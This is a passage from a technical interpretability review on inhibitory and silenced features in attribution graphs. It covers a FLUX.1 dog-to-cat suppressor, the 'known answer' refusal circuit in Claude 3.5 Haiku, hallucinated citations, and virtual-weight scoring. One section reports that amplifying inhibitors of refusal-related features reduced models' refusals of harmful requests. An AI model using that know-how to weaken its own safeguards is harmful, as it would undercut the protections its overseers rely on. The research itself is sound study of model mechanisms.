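Mazur and colleagues then suppressed the red feature together with three of its positive sources. On each of three prompts with unusual colors, 26 to 30 of the 30 images came out in the requested color. This confirms that the red associations matter, but the only sources the experiment changed were positive ones, so it is still unknown how much the features for "white" inhibited the red feature.

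The suppressor appeared in the graph of an image feature for cats. It is a text feature that fires most strongly on the word "dog" and has many negative edges, so Mazur and colleagues hypothesized that it suppresses cat features when the prompt is about a dog. They tested this on 12 scenes with three random seeds each, for 36 images per condition. Every intervention multiplied the chosen features' activations by a negative number. Three annotators compared the resulting images with the originals without knowing which intervention had produced each one.

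| Animal in the prompt | Features changed | Multiplier | Result in 36 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat features | −60 | The cat disappeared in 32 |
| Dog | Suppressor | −60 | A cat appeared in none |
| Dog | Dog features | −60 | The dog disappeared in 29, and a cat appeared in 1 |
| Dog | Dog features and suppressor | −20 and −30 | A cat replaced the dog in 13 |

A vision-language model that labeled the same images agreed with the annotators 88% of the time, so the labels themselves seem reliable.

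Mazur and colleagues conclude that turning a dog into a cat requires changing both the features that are present and those that suppress the cat. They had expected that changing the suppressor alone would have no effect, because other features would still produce a dog. But changing an irrelevant feature would also have had no effect, so the case for suppression depends on the result of changing both together.

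Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that this condition differed from the dog-only one both in including the suppressor and in using a weaker multiplier on the dog features. None of the four conditions changed the dog features alone at −20. The missing condition matters because suppressing an object in FLUX.1 sometimes produces a related one. In another of their experiments, a multiplier of −15 on the features for a baseball bat could turn the bat into a ball. Applying −20 to the dog features alone might likewise occasionally turn a dog into a cat.

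Another problem is that the negative multiplier makes the suppressor's negative edges positive, so the intervention promotes cats as well as removing any inhibition of them. Weakening one concept while promoting another can change an image even without a suppressor. Mazur and colleagues saw this with a red apple. Amplifying blue features had no visible effect, and suppressing red features mostly gave a green apple, but doing both gave a blue apple on 3 of 5 seeds. To find out whether the suppressor inhibits cats at its normal strength, an experimenter could set it to zero while keeping the dog features at −20, then compare the results with those from changing only the dog features.

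The cat feature may also have been inactive in the graph where the suppressor appeared. The suppressor is inactive on cat prompts, so its edges can appear only when something else, such as the word "dog", activates it. A default language-model graph would omit an inactive cat feature, but Mazur and colleagues build each graph backward from one feature chosen in advance and can trace the inputs to its pre-activation whether or not it fires.

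### How many edges are negative

Nobody seems to have published a count of the negative edges in real attribution graphs. We can't get one from the case studies, because researchers chose interesting cases. Mazur and colleagues, for example, inspected roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept the graphs that suggested a testable hypothesis. Kendiukhov's percentages describe ablation effects, not the edges of attribution graphs.

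Anyone with a set of graphs could easily count the negative edges, since every edge weight has a sign. But the count would be harder to interpret, because it would treat negligible and decisive edges the same. The negative edges' share of the total absolute weight would be more useful.

If the transcoder has no biases, negative edges into a feature always have less than half of the absolute weight. Every target feature in a default graph is active, so its inputs sum to more than its threshold, which is never below zero. The positive edges must therefore outweigh the negative ones. In the earlier worked example, with inputs of +3.0, +0.8, +0.1 and −1.6, the negative share is 29%. The limit can fail if a feature has a positive bias, and it doesn't apply to logits, which can be negative.

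This limit results from leaving inactive features out of the graph, so even a model full of strong inhibition would stay under it. A count from default graphs would therefore miss many of the cases where inhibition had the largest effect.

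## Features suppressed to zero

A default attribution graph has nodes only for active features, so it doesn't show inhibition that suppresses a feature to zero. An inhibitor that only halves a feature's activation does appear, with a negative edge to that feature.

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind listed features suppressed to zero among the open problems in a joint review of circuit research. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote in the review that a graph can explain what a model did, "but not why it didn't behave a different way".

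*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a feature can be inactive. Often the prompt gives it nothing to respond to, as with a feature for French cooking on a question about basketball. In other cases, the prompt produces large positive inputs to the feature, but negative inputs from other features offset them. Only the second case is inhibition, and a default graph omits the feature in both cases.

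Suppressed features are also hard to find because so many other features are inactive. In the per-layer transcoders that Swain and Dutta used, about 99% of features are inactive on any given prompt.

### Putting a silent feature back into the graph

If a researcher already suspects that a particular feature was suppressed, finding what suppressed it is easy. The pre-activation is a sum of linear contributions whether or not it reaches the threshold, so the edges into an inactive feature have exact weights. In Hanna and Ameisen's implementation, one backward pass computes all the edges into one target. An entire graph takes between a few seconds for Qwen-3 (0.6B) and a minute or two for Qwen-3 (14B), so a handful of extra targets adds very little time.

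The restored feature's outgoing edges all have zero weight, because their weights are proportional to its activation. Pruning ranks nodes by their influence on the output logits, and this feature has none, so the algorithm removes it and the edges into it. Pruning may also remove an inhibitor that mattered only because it silenced this feature.

Researchers therefore have to pin such nodes by hand. Lindsey and colleagues similarly tagged key nodes in their published graphs so that an extra round of pruning would keep them.

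A pinned node shows only which inputs suppressed the feature. To estimate the effect the feature would have had, a researcher has to replace its zero with a hypothetical activation and multiply that by the outgoing weights. One reasonable choice is the feature's activation on a similar prompt where it does fire. Another is the sum of its positive inputs, which is the activation it would reach without inhibition. Either way, the resulting edges are not part of the graph's exact accounting. Calculating them also requires assuming that attention patterns and normalization would have stayed the same if the feature had fired.

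### The known-answer circuit

The best-known case of a silenced feature comes from Lindsey and colleagues' study of what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. When the model is only continuing the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it names pickleball. It has no information about anyone of that name, but a guess is a sensible way to continue the sentence. When a user asks the chat assistant which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologizes and replies that it can't find a record of him, because fine-tuning has trained it not to guess.

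Lindsey and colleagues computed a graph for the first token of the apology and found two competing paths. In the weaker path, sports features promote naming a sport. The stronger path goes through a group of "can't answer" features, which fire when the assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks information. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a human and an assistant directly activate the "can't answer" features, so the "can't answer" features are active by default.

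"Unknown name" features add to this effect, and they also seem to be on by default. The name's tokens and a general feature for first names activate them. The model apparently treats a name as unfamiliar until something indicates otherwise.

If the model refuses by default, some mechanism must suppress refusal when the model can answer. Asked the same question about Michael Jordan, Haiku replies "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues computed a graph for this prompt that focused on the "can't answer" features they had found on the Batkin prompt. Each was either inactive or weaker than before. Features related to Michael Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which had negative edges to the "can't answer" features.

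A default graph could have included the inhibitory edges into the "can't answer" features that were only weakened. The edges into the features that reached zero were visible only because Lindsey and colleagues had chosen those features as targets in advance, and they knew which ones to choose because of the Batkin prompt.

### A paper credited to the wrong author

The same circuit may explain a hallucination. When a user asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is famous in deep learning, Karpathy's field, but he didn't co-write it. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, the model said it couldn't confidently name one.

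On the Batson prompt, the "can't answer" features were active and none of the "known answer" features were. On the Karpathy prompt, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they had negative edges to the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features suppressed the model's default refusal because Karpathy's name was familiar, even though the model couldn't name one of his papers. With the refusal suppressed, the model made a plausible guess.

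In this account, the suppression works normally but happens when it shouldn't. A model that recognizes a name usually has some information about the person, but it may not have the particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues think the circuits that estimate whether the model can answer may be separate from those that produce the answer.

### What the interventions support

Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing the activations of these feature groups on all four prompts.

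| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Promote the "known answer" and "known entity" features | The model names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan | Inhibit the "known answer" features | The model sometimes gives answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan | Activate the "unknown name" features | No refusal |
| Josh Batson | Activate the "known answer" features | The model makes up an answer |
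| Andrej Karpathy | Strongly inhibit the "known answer" and "known entity" features | The model eventually refuses |

The Batkin and Batson results fit the circuit well. On the Batson prompt, activating the "known answer" features weakened both the "can't answer" and the "unknown name" features, and stronger interventions weakened them more.

The Jordan results are less convincing. "Underspecified" suggests uncertainty, but it isn't the model's normal refusal. The prompt's request for a one-word answer probably doesn't explain the odd replies, because the Batkin prompt also asked for one word and the model still apologized at length.

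Lindsey and colleagues were surprised that the "unknown name" features didn't cause a refusal. The "known answer" features were still active and subtracting from the "can't answer" features, and the added excitation may have been too weak to overcome their effect. The result is therefore consistent with the circuit, but it means the "unknown name" features alone don't determine whether the model refuses.

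The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activations, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues similarly found across their experiments that setting a feature to zero often barely changed the output, so they had to use negative multiples of its original activation.

An inhibitor with a negative activation excites its targets, as in the FLUX.1 experiment on the "dog" suppressor. The refusal on the Karpathy prompt therefore shows that these features can control whether the model refuses, but not that their weak natural activity was preventing a refusal. Showing that would require the model to refuse when the features are set to exactly zero.

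### Related evidence from other models

The work on Haiku built on a finding from *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They used sparse autoencoders on the Gemma 2 models to look for features that distinguish known from unknown athletes, movies, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They compared how often each feature fired on the last token of known and unknown names. The best features separated the two groups across all four types of entity.

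When Ferrando and colleagues amplified the main "unknown entity" feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Amplifying the "known entity" feature reduced refusals only slightly. These interventions were also strong, at around twice the size of the residual stream. The results show the features can influence refusal, but Ferrando and colleagues didn't compute edges between features, so the inhibitory connections are new in the Haiku study.

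Refusal may not be the default in every model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. The model answered 402 incorrectly and refused 147. All 147 were about events after its training cutoff. One autoencoder feature fired on every refusal. It promotes the word "As", which opens most of the refusals. No comparable feature marked the wrong answers. Kazei concludes that this model attempts an answer by default and that refusing is the special state.

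If that is right, suppression isn't needed to explain a wrong answer from Qwen3-1.7B, because nothing would have activated its refusal features. The evidence is limited because Kazei searched a single autoencoder, which captured about half of the variation in the model's activity. A feature that marks wrong answers could be in the other half. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly, which Kazei considers closer to Haiku's behavior.

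### Finding silent features by contrast

Ameisen and colleagues expect contrastive pairs to be central to many future analyses. A researcher finds two similar prompts on which the model behaves differently, then looks at features active on at least one of them. The Batkin and Jordan prompts are a good pair because they differ only in a surname.

Running a second prompt takes little compute, but it doesn't isolate the suppressed features. The features that fire for Batkin and not for Jordan include the "can't answer" features and also any that merely respond to the letters of "Batkin". To separate them, the researcher has to compute the edges into each candidate on the Jordan prompt. A suppressed feature will have substantial positive inputs outweighed by negative ones, whereas a feature for the spelling of "Batkin" will have little input of either kind.

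The method requires finding a prompt that produces the alternative behavior. It also misses any feature that is inactive on both prompts, including one that could have led to a third response nobody considered.

Swain and Dutta applied the idea to about 86,000 prompts, which they ran through each of five models. They had another model label the responses, then looked for features that fired more on refused harmful requests than on benign ones. For Qwen3-8B, this narrowed the 35,831 features that had fired at least once to 50 candidates. The filtering takes under a minute once the model has processed all the prompts.

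They then rank the candidates by multiplying three quantities: how well the residual stream matches the feature's encoder, how much negative input the feature receives from active features, and how often removing it turns a refusal into compliance. When they compared refused requests with reworded versions that the models accepted, the highest-ranked features mostly received more negative input and fired less on the reworded versions. Amplifying the inhibitors without changing the prompt also reduced refusals, much more than amplifying random features from the same layers did.

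This is the most extensive evidence so far that inhibition of particular features can change what a model does, but it is more relevant to weakened features than to those suppressed to zero. A feature must be active on some refused prompts to be listed as a candidate, and even the one that lost the most activation kept a fifth of it.

The score also works poorly for completely suppressed features. Swain and Dutta measure how strongly the prompt drives a feature by the match between its encoder and the residual stream. But the inhibitors have already written to that residual stream, so the match is essentially the pre-activation after inhibition. A feature with positive inputs of 10 and negative inputs of −10 would appear to have no drive. Adding back the amount the negative inputs subtracted would give a better measure.

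Another option is to keep the prompt the same and change the model. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) use an existing technique to rewrite a single fact in a model's weights, for example so that Gemma-2-2B places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They use the same CLT to compute attribution graphs before and after the edit, then look for features that have appeared or disappeared. Because the prompt is the same, these changes can't be due to different tokens.

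Across 500 edits, about 94% of the features in the edited model's graph counted as newly active, which is far too many. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much activations shift on control prompts about facts the edit should not affect, and kept only features whose shift was larger than 99% of the control shifts. This left 14%.

The edit also moves the model's activations away from those the CLT was trained on. On edited prompts, the score for how much of the output the graph explains through features rather than errors fell by about 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Some of the new features may therefore be artifacts.

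The features that appeared seem to matter as a group. Friedman and Song activated the top-ranked 5% in the unedited model and raised the logit of the new answer by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen by their influence in the graph. However, the comparison doesn't show why a feature was inactive before the edit. The edit may have removed an inhibitor or given the feature a new source of excitation. As with contrasting prompts, distinguishing these explanations requires examining the edges into the feature in the original model.

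### One ablation away

Contrastive methods require someone to think of the alternative behavior first. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a search that would avoid this requirement by ablating active features one at a time and recording which inactive features start to fire. They describe such features as "one ablation away" from being active.

For direct effects, the condition is simple. Let $\theta_t$ be the threshold of a silent feature $t$ and $h_t$ its pre-activation. The feature is one ablation away if some active feature $s$ has a negative edge to it such that

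$$h_t - A_{s\to t} > \theta_t$$

Subtracting a negative edge raises the pre-activation, so this asks whether the feature would cross its threshold without that one inhibitor.

The search takes a lot of computation but may be feasible. With 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt requires about 4,700 ablations. After each one, the researcher has to check all the later features at the affected positions. Working backward from every inactive feature would instead require tens of millions of passes at each position.

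A bigger weakness is that the search can miss a feature suppressed by several inhibitors. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1, positive inputs of 3.5 and two inhibitors that each subtract 3. Removing either inhibitor raises the pre-activation only to 0.5, so the feature stays silent and the search misses it. The search might miss the known-answer circuit this way, because several "known answer" and "known entity" features inhibit the same targets. Testing every pair of active features would catch more of these cases, but our 20-token prompt has about 11 million pairs.

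The search would also find features that don't matter. Some silent features are just below their thresholds and would fire after almost any disturbance, so the researcher would still have to test whether each released feature affects the output.

No published study appears to have run this search on an attribution graph. In the closest experiment, Kendiukhov removed 120 features one at a time from a model of gene activity and recorded every later feature that changed. The removals produced roughly 10,000 increases in other features. These could include increases in features that were already active, but the total gives some idea of how long a list of candidates might be.

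Repeated ablation has uncovered dormant features in language models too. Swain and Dutta cite a 2025 study by Nirmalendu Prakash and colleagues, who removed refusal features step by step and found that previously inactive ones became active.

### Attributing to a chosen target

Once a researcher has a candidate, the simplest approach is to make it the endpoint of the graph. The software then measures every node's influence on the candidate's pre-activation instead of on the output logits. The candidate no longer needs outgoing edges to survive pruning, and its inhibitors keep their scores. Mazur and colleagues built their FLUX.1 graphs this way, working backward from chosen features. The method takes little extra work, but the graph gives no information about silent features that nobody has picked as candidates.

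A token can also be the target, even one the model was unlikely to produce. Haiku tends to begin refusals with "I", so a researcher could compute the edges into the "I" logit on the Jordan prompt. These edges would show which active features directly lower that logit. They wouldn't show the suppression of the "can't answer" features, because an inactive feature has no edge to the logit and its inhibitors therefore have no path to the logit through it.

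The target of a graph can also be a linear probe instead of a feature or token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applies circuit tracing to these probes, simple classifiers that read a property from the model's internal activity. A probe's score is a weighted sum with no threshold, so inhibition can lower it without making it vanish. If a probe predicts whether the model is about to refuse, a graph traced back from its score could show what is suppressing refusal, with no need to guess which refusal features are involved.

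A probe can predict a behavior from information the model doesn't use to produce it. Kazei found that two probes for refusal, trained on the same activity before and after normalization, were equally accurate, but pushing the model along one probe's direction had half the effect of pushing it along the other's. A graph built back from a probe is therefore informative about a behavior only to the extent that the probe's direction affects that behavior.

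### Whether silent features are worth the effort

Researchers have reasonable grounds for leaving silent features out. Ameisen and colleagues consider sparsity essential to their method because it lets a researcher focus on a small number of features out of tens of millions. A silent feature also contributes exactly zero to everything after it, so the active features and the other nodes fully account for every logit. Adding specific silent features makes the analysis depend on hypotheses formed beforehand, though attribution graphs were supposed to help generate hypotheses.

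This argument holds for explaining how the model arrived at its output, but not for explaining why it didn't do something else. A graph traced back from the false paper title could show how the model chose a famous work in Karpathy's field. It would leave out the suppressed refusal, which someone trying to prevent such hallucinations most needs to understand. The logit for starting an apology was low partly because the "can't answer" features added too little to it, and the missing contribution doesn't appear as a term in the logit's sum.

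The objection applies more strongly to studying silent features one by one. Swain and Dutta found that restoring a single weakened feature rarely brought a refusal back, which suggests that refusal depends on many features. Friedman and Song likewise found that individual features rarely changed a logit much, and Lindsey and colleagues intervened on groups of features throughout. Silent features are probably best studied in groups too.

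The number of inactive features is less of an obstacle when the question is specific. Almost all of Haiku's 30 million features are unrelated to refusing to name Michael Jordan's sport, but a single contrasting prompt was enough to find a group that is related. This approach doesn't help with suppressed behaviors that nobody has thought to look for, so Ameisen and colleagues still want a search that works without a hypothesis.

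## Weights that hold across prompts

Researchers could search for suppression without a hypothesis by starting from the weights instead of a prompt. A default graph drops an edge when the target feature is inactive, but the virtual weight between the two features stays the same. In principle, researchers could find the inhibitors of a "can't answer" feature by listing the features with the most negative weights onto it.

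Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight from a CLT feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ to a feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ as an inner product:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell},\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t} \Big\rangle$$

The weight is zero if the two vectors are perpendicular. It leaves out everything that travels through attention.

Some of these weights are easy to interpret. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the inputs to features for harmful requests include features for many specific kinds of harm. Most of the weights are much harder to interpret.

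### Interference

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than a CLT has features, so the features' vectors can't all be perpendicular. Two unrelated features can therefore have a large virtual weight between them, positive or negative. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model, many led to features with no clear connection to games.

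An unfamiliar connection might still be useful to the model in some way the researcher has missed. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe a connection that clearly isn't useful in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer that can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so a badly trained transcoder can't explain it.

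Ignoring small weights doesn't solve the problem, because real and interfering weights can overlap in size. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, found this overlap in some of the small networks they trained to represent a known circuit in too few dimensions. They consider defining interference either as the difference between the weights the network learned and those it would have learned with enough dimensions, or as the weights whose removal leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. Applying either definition to a CLT with 30 million features would take a lot of compute, since it has hundreds of trillions of feature pairs.

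Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable. The "utions" weight is harmful whether or not Cammarata is right.

### Correcting for co-activation

If two features never fire together, a positive weight between them has no effect on the target's activation. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rescale each virtual weight by how often, and how strongly, its two features are active at the same time. The simpler version is the expected residual attribution (ERA):

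$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V_{st}$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the tokens of a large text sample, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)$ is one where the target is active and zero elsewhere. ERA is thus the source's average contribution through the residual stream, counting only tokens where the target is active.

Weak activations are often polysemantic, so the second version gives more weight to tokens where the target fires strongly. This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

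$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

Sorting the game feature's connections by TWERA removed many unrelated ones and kept sensible ones, such as the one with a feature for ultimate frisbee. But it also moved some connections with tiny virtual weights to the top because their features fire together so often. As *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out, relying on how often features fire together also makes the ranking depend on the text sample.

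TWERA has still proved useful. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner used it to list the later features that a given feature promotes or suppresses. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 which of several similar-looking features would change an answer when steered. Giving Claude these lists along with the texts that activate each feature, rather than the texts alone, improved its score from 0.457 to 0.381, where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. The test had only ten groups of features.

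### Perfect inhibition gets a score of zero

Both corrections fail when a source feature always silences its target. The two features are then never active together, so the expectation in each formula is zero, and so is its product with any virtual weight.

Suppose a source feature fires with an activation of 4 on a tenth of all tokens. On those tokens, the target feature would fire at 3 without the source. The target also fires at 3 on another tenth of tokens, where the source is inactive. The target's threshold is 1, and the source affects it only through the residual stream.

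| Virtual weight | Target's activation when the source fires | Activation lost | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.6 | 0.4 | −0.04 | −0.19 |
| −0.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.16 | −0.51 |
| −0.6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| −6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The corrected weights grow with the inhibition until the target reaches its threshold, then fall to zero when the inhibition has its greatest effect. Sorting this source's connections by either measure would put the two strongest inhibitory weights last.

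In a large text sample, few inhibitors will silence their targets every time. On the Karpathy prompt, for example, the "known answer" features fired too weakly to rule out some activity in the "can't answer" features. A few such tokens would make the corrected weight nonzero but still far too small, because tokens where the inhibitor fully silenced its target would add nothing to the average. TWERA also understates partial inhibition, because a source that lowers its target's activation makes that token count for less in the average.

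Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA handles inhibition poorly and that any filter based on co-activation will miss cases where one feature consistently prevents another from firing. The attribution formula causes this problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the formula assumes the target is active, so it can't establish that the source made the target fire. For the same reason, it can't establish that the source kept the target silent.

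Olah and colleagues used toy experiments to compare low-compute ways of picking out real weights, including versions of both corrections. The circuits they describe either pass each feature straight through or use random weights between 0 and 1. These circuits have no inhibitory connections, so the experiments don't test whether the corrections miss them.

### Large weights that nothing seems to use

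Ameisen and colleagues checked how many virtual weights connect features that are ever active together. They took 1,000 features from their graphs of addition prompts, spread evenly across layers, and computed the weights of all their incoming and outgoing connections. They then looked for co-activation in about 150 million tokens of the CLT's training data. They used the 18-layer model, although Turner and colleagues later attribute the result to Haiku.

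Most weights were small, and many of these connected features that never fired together. Large negative weights were much rarer among pairs that did fire together than among all pairs. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that never fired together.

The positive weights are the better evidence of interference. A very large positive weight should help its target fire whenever the source does, so if the two never fire together, the connection has no visible use. This evidence is incomplete because other inputs might keep the target from firing, or the features might fire together on rare text outside the sample. The sample was about a twentieth of the 3 billion tokens used to train the largest CLT for this model.

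If two features never fire together and have a large negative weight between them, the source may be suppressing the target, in which case the lack of co-activation shows that the inhibition works. Alternatively, the target might be inactive even without the inhibition. For example, a feature for Hebrew text and one for C++ syntax might seldom share a token even with no weight between them.

Networks can develop large negative weights for the second reason. In one toy model, Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features, and each example activated two features from one set and none from the other. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. The task doesn't require either set to suppress the other, because the features of the absent set receive no input of their own.

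The likely explanation is that a stray positive input can make a silent feature fire when it shouldn't, whereas a stray negative input can't lower an activation that is already zero. Training therefore does little to remove large negative weights between features that don't occur together. Some of these weights may help by cancelling stray positive input from the other active feature.

### Asking what would happen without the weight

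To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher can look at the tokens where the source fires and calculate what the target would do without it. Turner and colleagues use this kind of counterfactual score. In the notation used here, the effect of the weight on one token is

$$\Delta_{st} = a_t - \text{JumpReLU}\big(h_t - a_s V_{st}\big)$$

where $h_t$ is the target's actual pre-activation. The second term is the activation the target would have if the source's contribution were gone. In the invented example, the score is −3 for a virtual weight of −0.6 and also for −6, since removing either would let the target fire at 3. If the target would have been silent anyway, the score is zero.

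Turner and colleagues convert these effects on features into an "effectiveness" score, which estimates how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities. They also measure "helpfulness", the average increase in loss when they remove the weight. The "utions" weight is large, but it is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", and its helpfulness is negative.

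The scores also revealed useful inhibition. One feature fires mainly on line breaks in code blocks. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but a second route through attention almost exactly cancels those inputs, so the weights misleadingly suggest that the feature tracks location in the text. The line-break token itself has only a weak positive weight.

The most effective weights onto this feature include strongly negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Line breaks and other whitespace receive similar input from surrounding code, such as the word "public". Because of the negative weights, a whitespace token needs more of that input to activate the feature, so the feature fires strongly only on line breaks. These weights would score low under ERA because the feature is inactive or weak on the tokens where they suppress it.

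In this case, tokens inhibit a feature. A one-layer model has no later features for its features to inhibit, so the study doesn't show how often one feature silences another. It does suggest that negative weights matter overall, since they had about 30% of the total effectiveness across all 331 million virtual weights. That total includes weights onto output tokens and attention scores as well as features.

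Turner and colleagues report that effectiveness gives results similar to ERA. However, the version of ERA they tested already used counterfactual effects for weights onto features, so the similarity doesn't mean that the original formula can detect silencing.

The counterfactual score and the search for features "one ablation away" from firing both miss a target that several inhibitors can each silence alone.

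Scoring every weight this way would be impractical for a large CLT, but checking one suspicious weight requires only the target's pre-activation and one subtraction for each token where the source fires. A nonzero score then identifies particular tokens on which to test the original model. It is less certain that anyone will build a version for large models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from fully decomposing models toward research with nearer-term uses in safety.

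### Keeping to a narrow domain

A simpler way to reduce interference is to study only features relevant to one task. Ameisen and colleagues used the 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least ten of them. For the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features. Most of the virtual weights between them made sense given which sums each feature responds to. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promote features for a result ending in 5.

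This filter preserves inhibitory weights better than ERA or TWERA because it considers each feature separately. Two features can both pass without ever firing on the same problem. If a feature for sums ending in 5 silenced one for sums ending in 6, both would remain in the set, along with the negative weight between them.

Such a weight may pass the filter and still have no effect, since the two features respond to different sums and might never fire together even without it. With only 10,000 possible inputs, a researcher can check by computing the counterfactual score on every one. The filter also misses any feature that stays suppressed throughout the task, as a feature for refusing to do arithmetic would if it were suppressed on all 10,000 problems.

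### Training with few connections

Researchers can also try to prevent interference during training. Turner and colleagues describe sparsely connected CLTs, which learn a mask that removes most of the virtual weights, so each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. The mask is the same for every prompt. Training penalizes the number of connections while requiring the CLT to reconstruct the model's activity.

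In principle, the mask should keep negative weights that silence features that would otherwise fire. Removing one would let the feature fire where it shouldn't and make the reconstruction worse. Removing a negative weight onto a feature that would be silent anyway doesn't hurt the reconstruction, so the penalty favors removing it.

Learning a mask over every possible connection takes a lot of memory. One way to save memory is to learn a mask only for connections between features that often fire together. Another is to compute only the connections into features that an ordinary CLT has already found active. Both shortcuts would discard perfect inhibitors before training could show that they were needed.

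Another approach is to train the language model itself to be sparse, with most of its weights at zero. Turner and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues, who found that sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable. They also cite a replication by Drori, who found that the small, readable circuits extracted from such models can misrepresent what the model computes. A missing inhibitory connection in one of these circuits is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use inhibition there.

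## Inhibition through frozen attention and normalization

Virtual weights leave out all effects that pass through attention. Attribution graphs include what attention heads carry between positions, but treat attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants. If one feature inhibits another by changing one of these quantities, the graph has no edge for that effect, even if both features are active and the effect is large.

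This happens because the software computes an edge weight as the source's activation times a derivative, the rate at which the target's pre-activation changes as the source changes. The derivative of a constant is zero, so a frozen quantity transmits no attribution. Hanna and Ameisen note that their edges therefore leave out a feature's influence on attention patterns.

### What a head carries and where it attends

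The output of an attention head at position $q$ is a weighted sum over the positions $k$ it can attend to:

$$o_q = \sum_k A_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k$$

Here $A_{qk}$ is the attention weight, $x_k$ is the normalized residual stream at position $k$, and $W_{OV}$ is the matrix of the head's OV circuit. By the product rule, a small change in the output has two parts:

$$\mathrm{d}o_q = \sum_k A_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{d}x_k \;+\; \sum_k \mathrm{d}A_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k$$

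The left-hand sum is the effect of changing what the head carries, and the right-hand sum is the effect of changing where it attends. Freezing the attention pattern sets $\mathrm{d}A_{qk}$ to zero, so the graph keeps only the left-hand sum.

Inhibition through the OV circuit therefore still appears in the graph. Suppose a source feature has an activation of 4 at an earlier position, and a head gives that position half of its attention. At full attention, the OV matrix would turn each unit of the source's activation into −0.8 of input to the target. The edge weight is then 4 × 0.5 × (−0.8) = −1.6.

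Inhibition through the QK circuit does not appear in the graph. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between positions A and B. Full attention to A would add 4 to the target's pre-activation, and full attention to B would add nothing, so the head contributes +2. Another feature, active at the position the head attends from, then raises B's attention score by ln 3 (about 1.1). After the softmax converts scores to weights, B gets three times as much attention as A.

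| | Attention to A | Attention to B | Edge from the source at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the feature | 1/2 | 1/2 | +2 |
| With the feature | 1/4 | 3/4 | +1 |

The feature has halved the target's input from this head, but the graph has no edge for this effect. It contains only the edge of +1 from A, which makes A look like a weak source. If the target had a threshold of 1.5 and no other inputs, the feature would have silenced it, and a default graph would contain neither the target nor the edge from A.

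A negative edge subtracts the same amount regardless of the target's other inputs. When the feature moves attention away from A, it instead halves whatever the head carries from there, so if the source at A were ten times as strong, its contribution would fall from 20 to 10. Attention can also weaken the input from one position without changing the target's inputs through other heads, which a subtractive inhibitor can't do.

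A short formula gives the condition for small changes. Let $u_k$ be what full attention to position $k$ would add to the target, and let $h = \sum_k A_k u_k$ be what the head actually adds. If $s_j$ is the attention score of position $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(u_j - h)$$

Raising a position's attention score lowers the target whenever that position contributes less to the target than the head's current average. Raising position B's score therefore lowers the target as long as B contributes less than A, even if nothing at B opposes the target.

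An edge based on this derivative would not be exact. In the example, the derivative times ln 3 is −1.10 if calculated without the feature and −0.82 if calculated with it, whereas the true change is −1. The incoming edges would also no longer add up to the target's pre-activation, and preserving that sum is the main reason for freezing the patterns.

### Prompts where attention does the work

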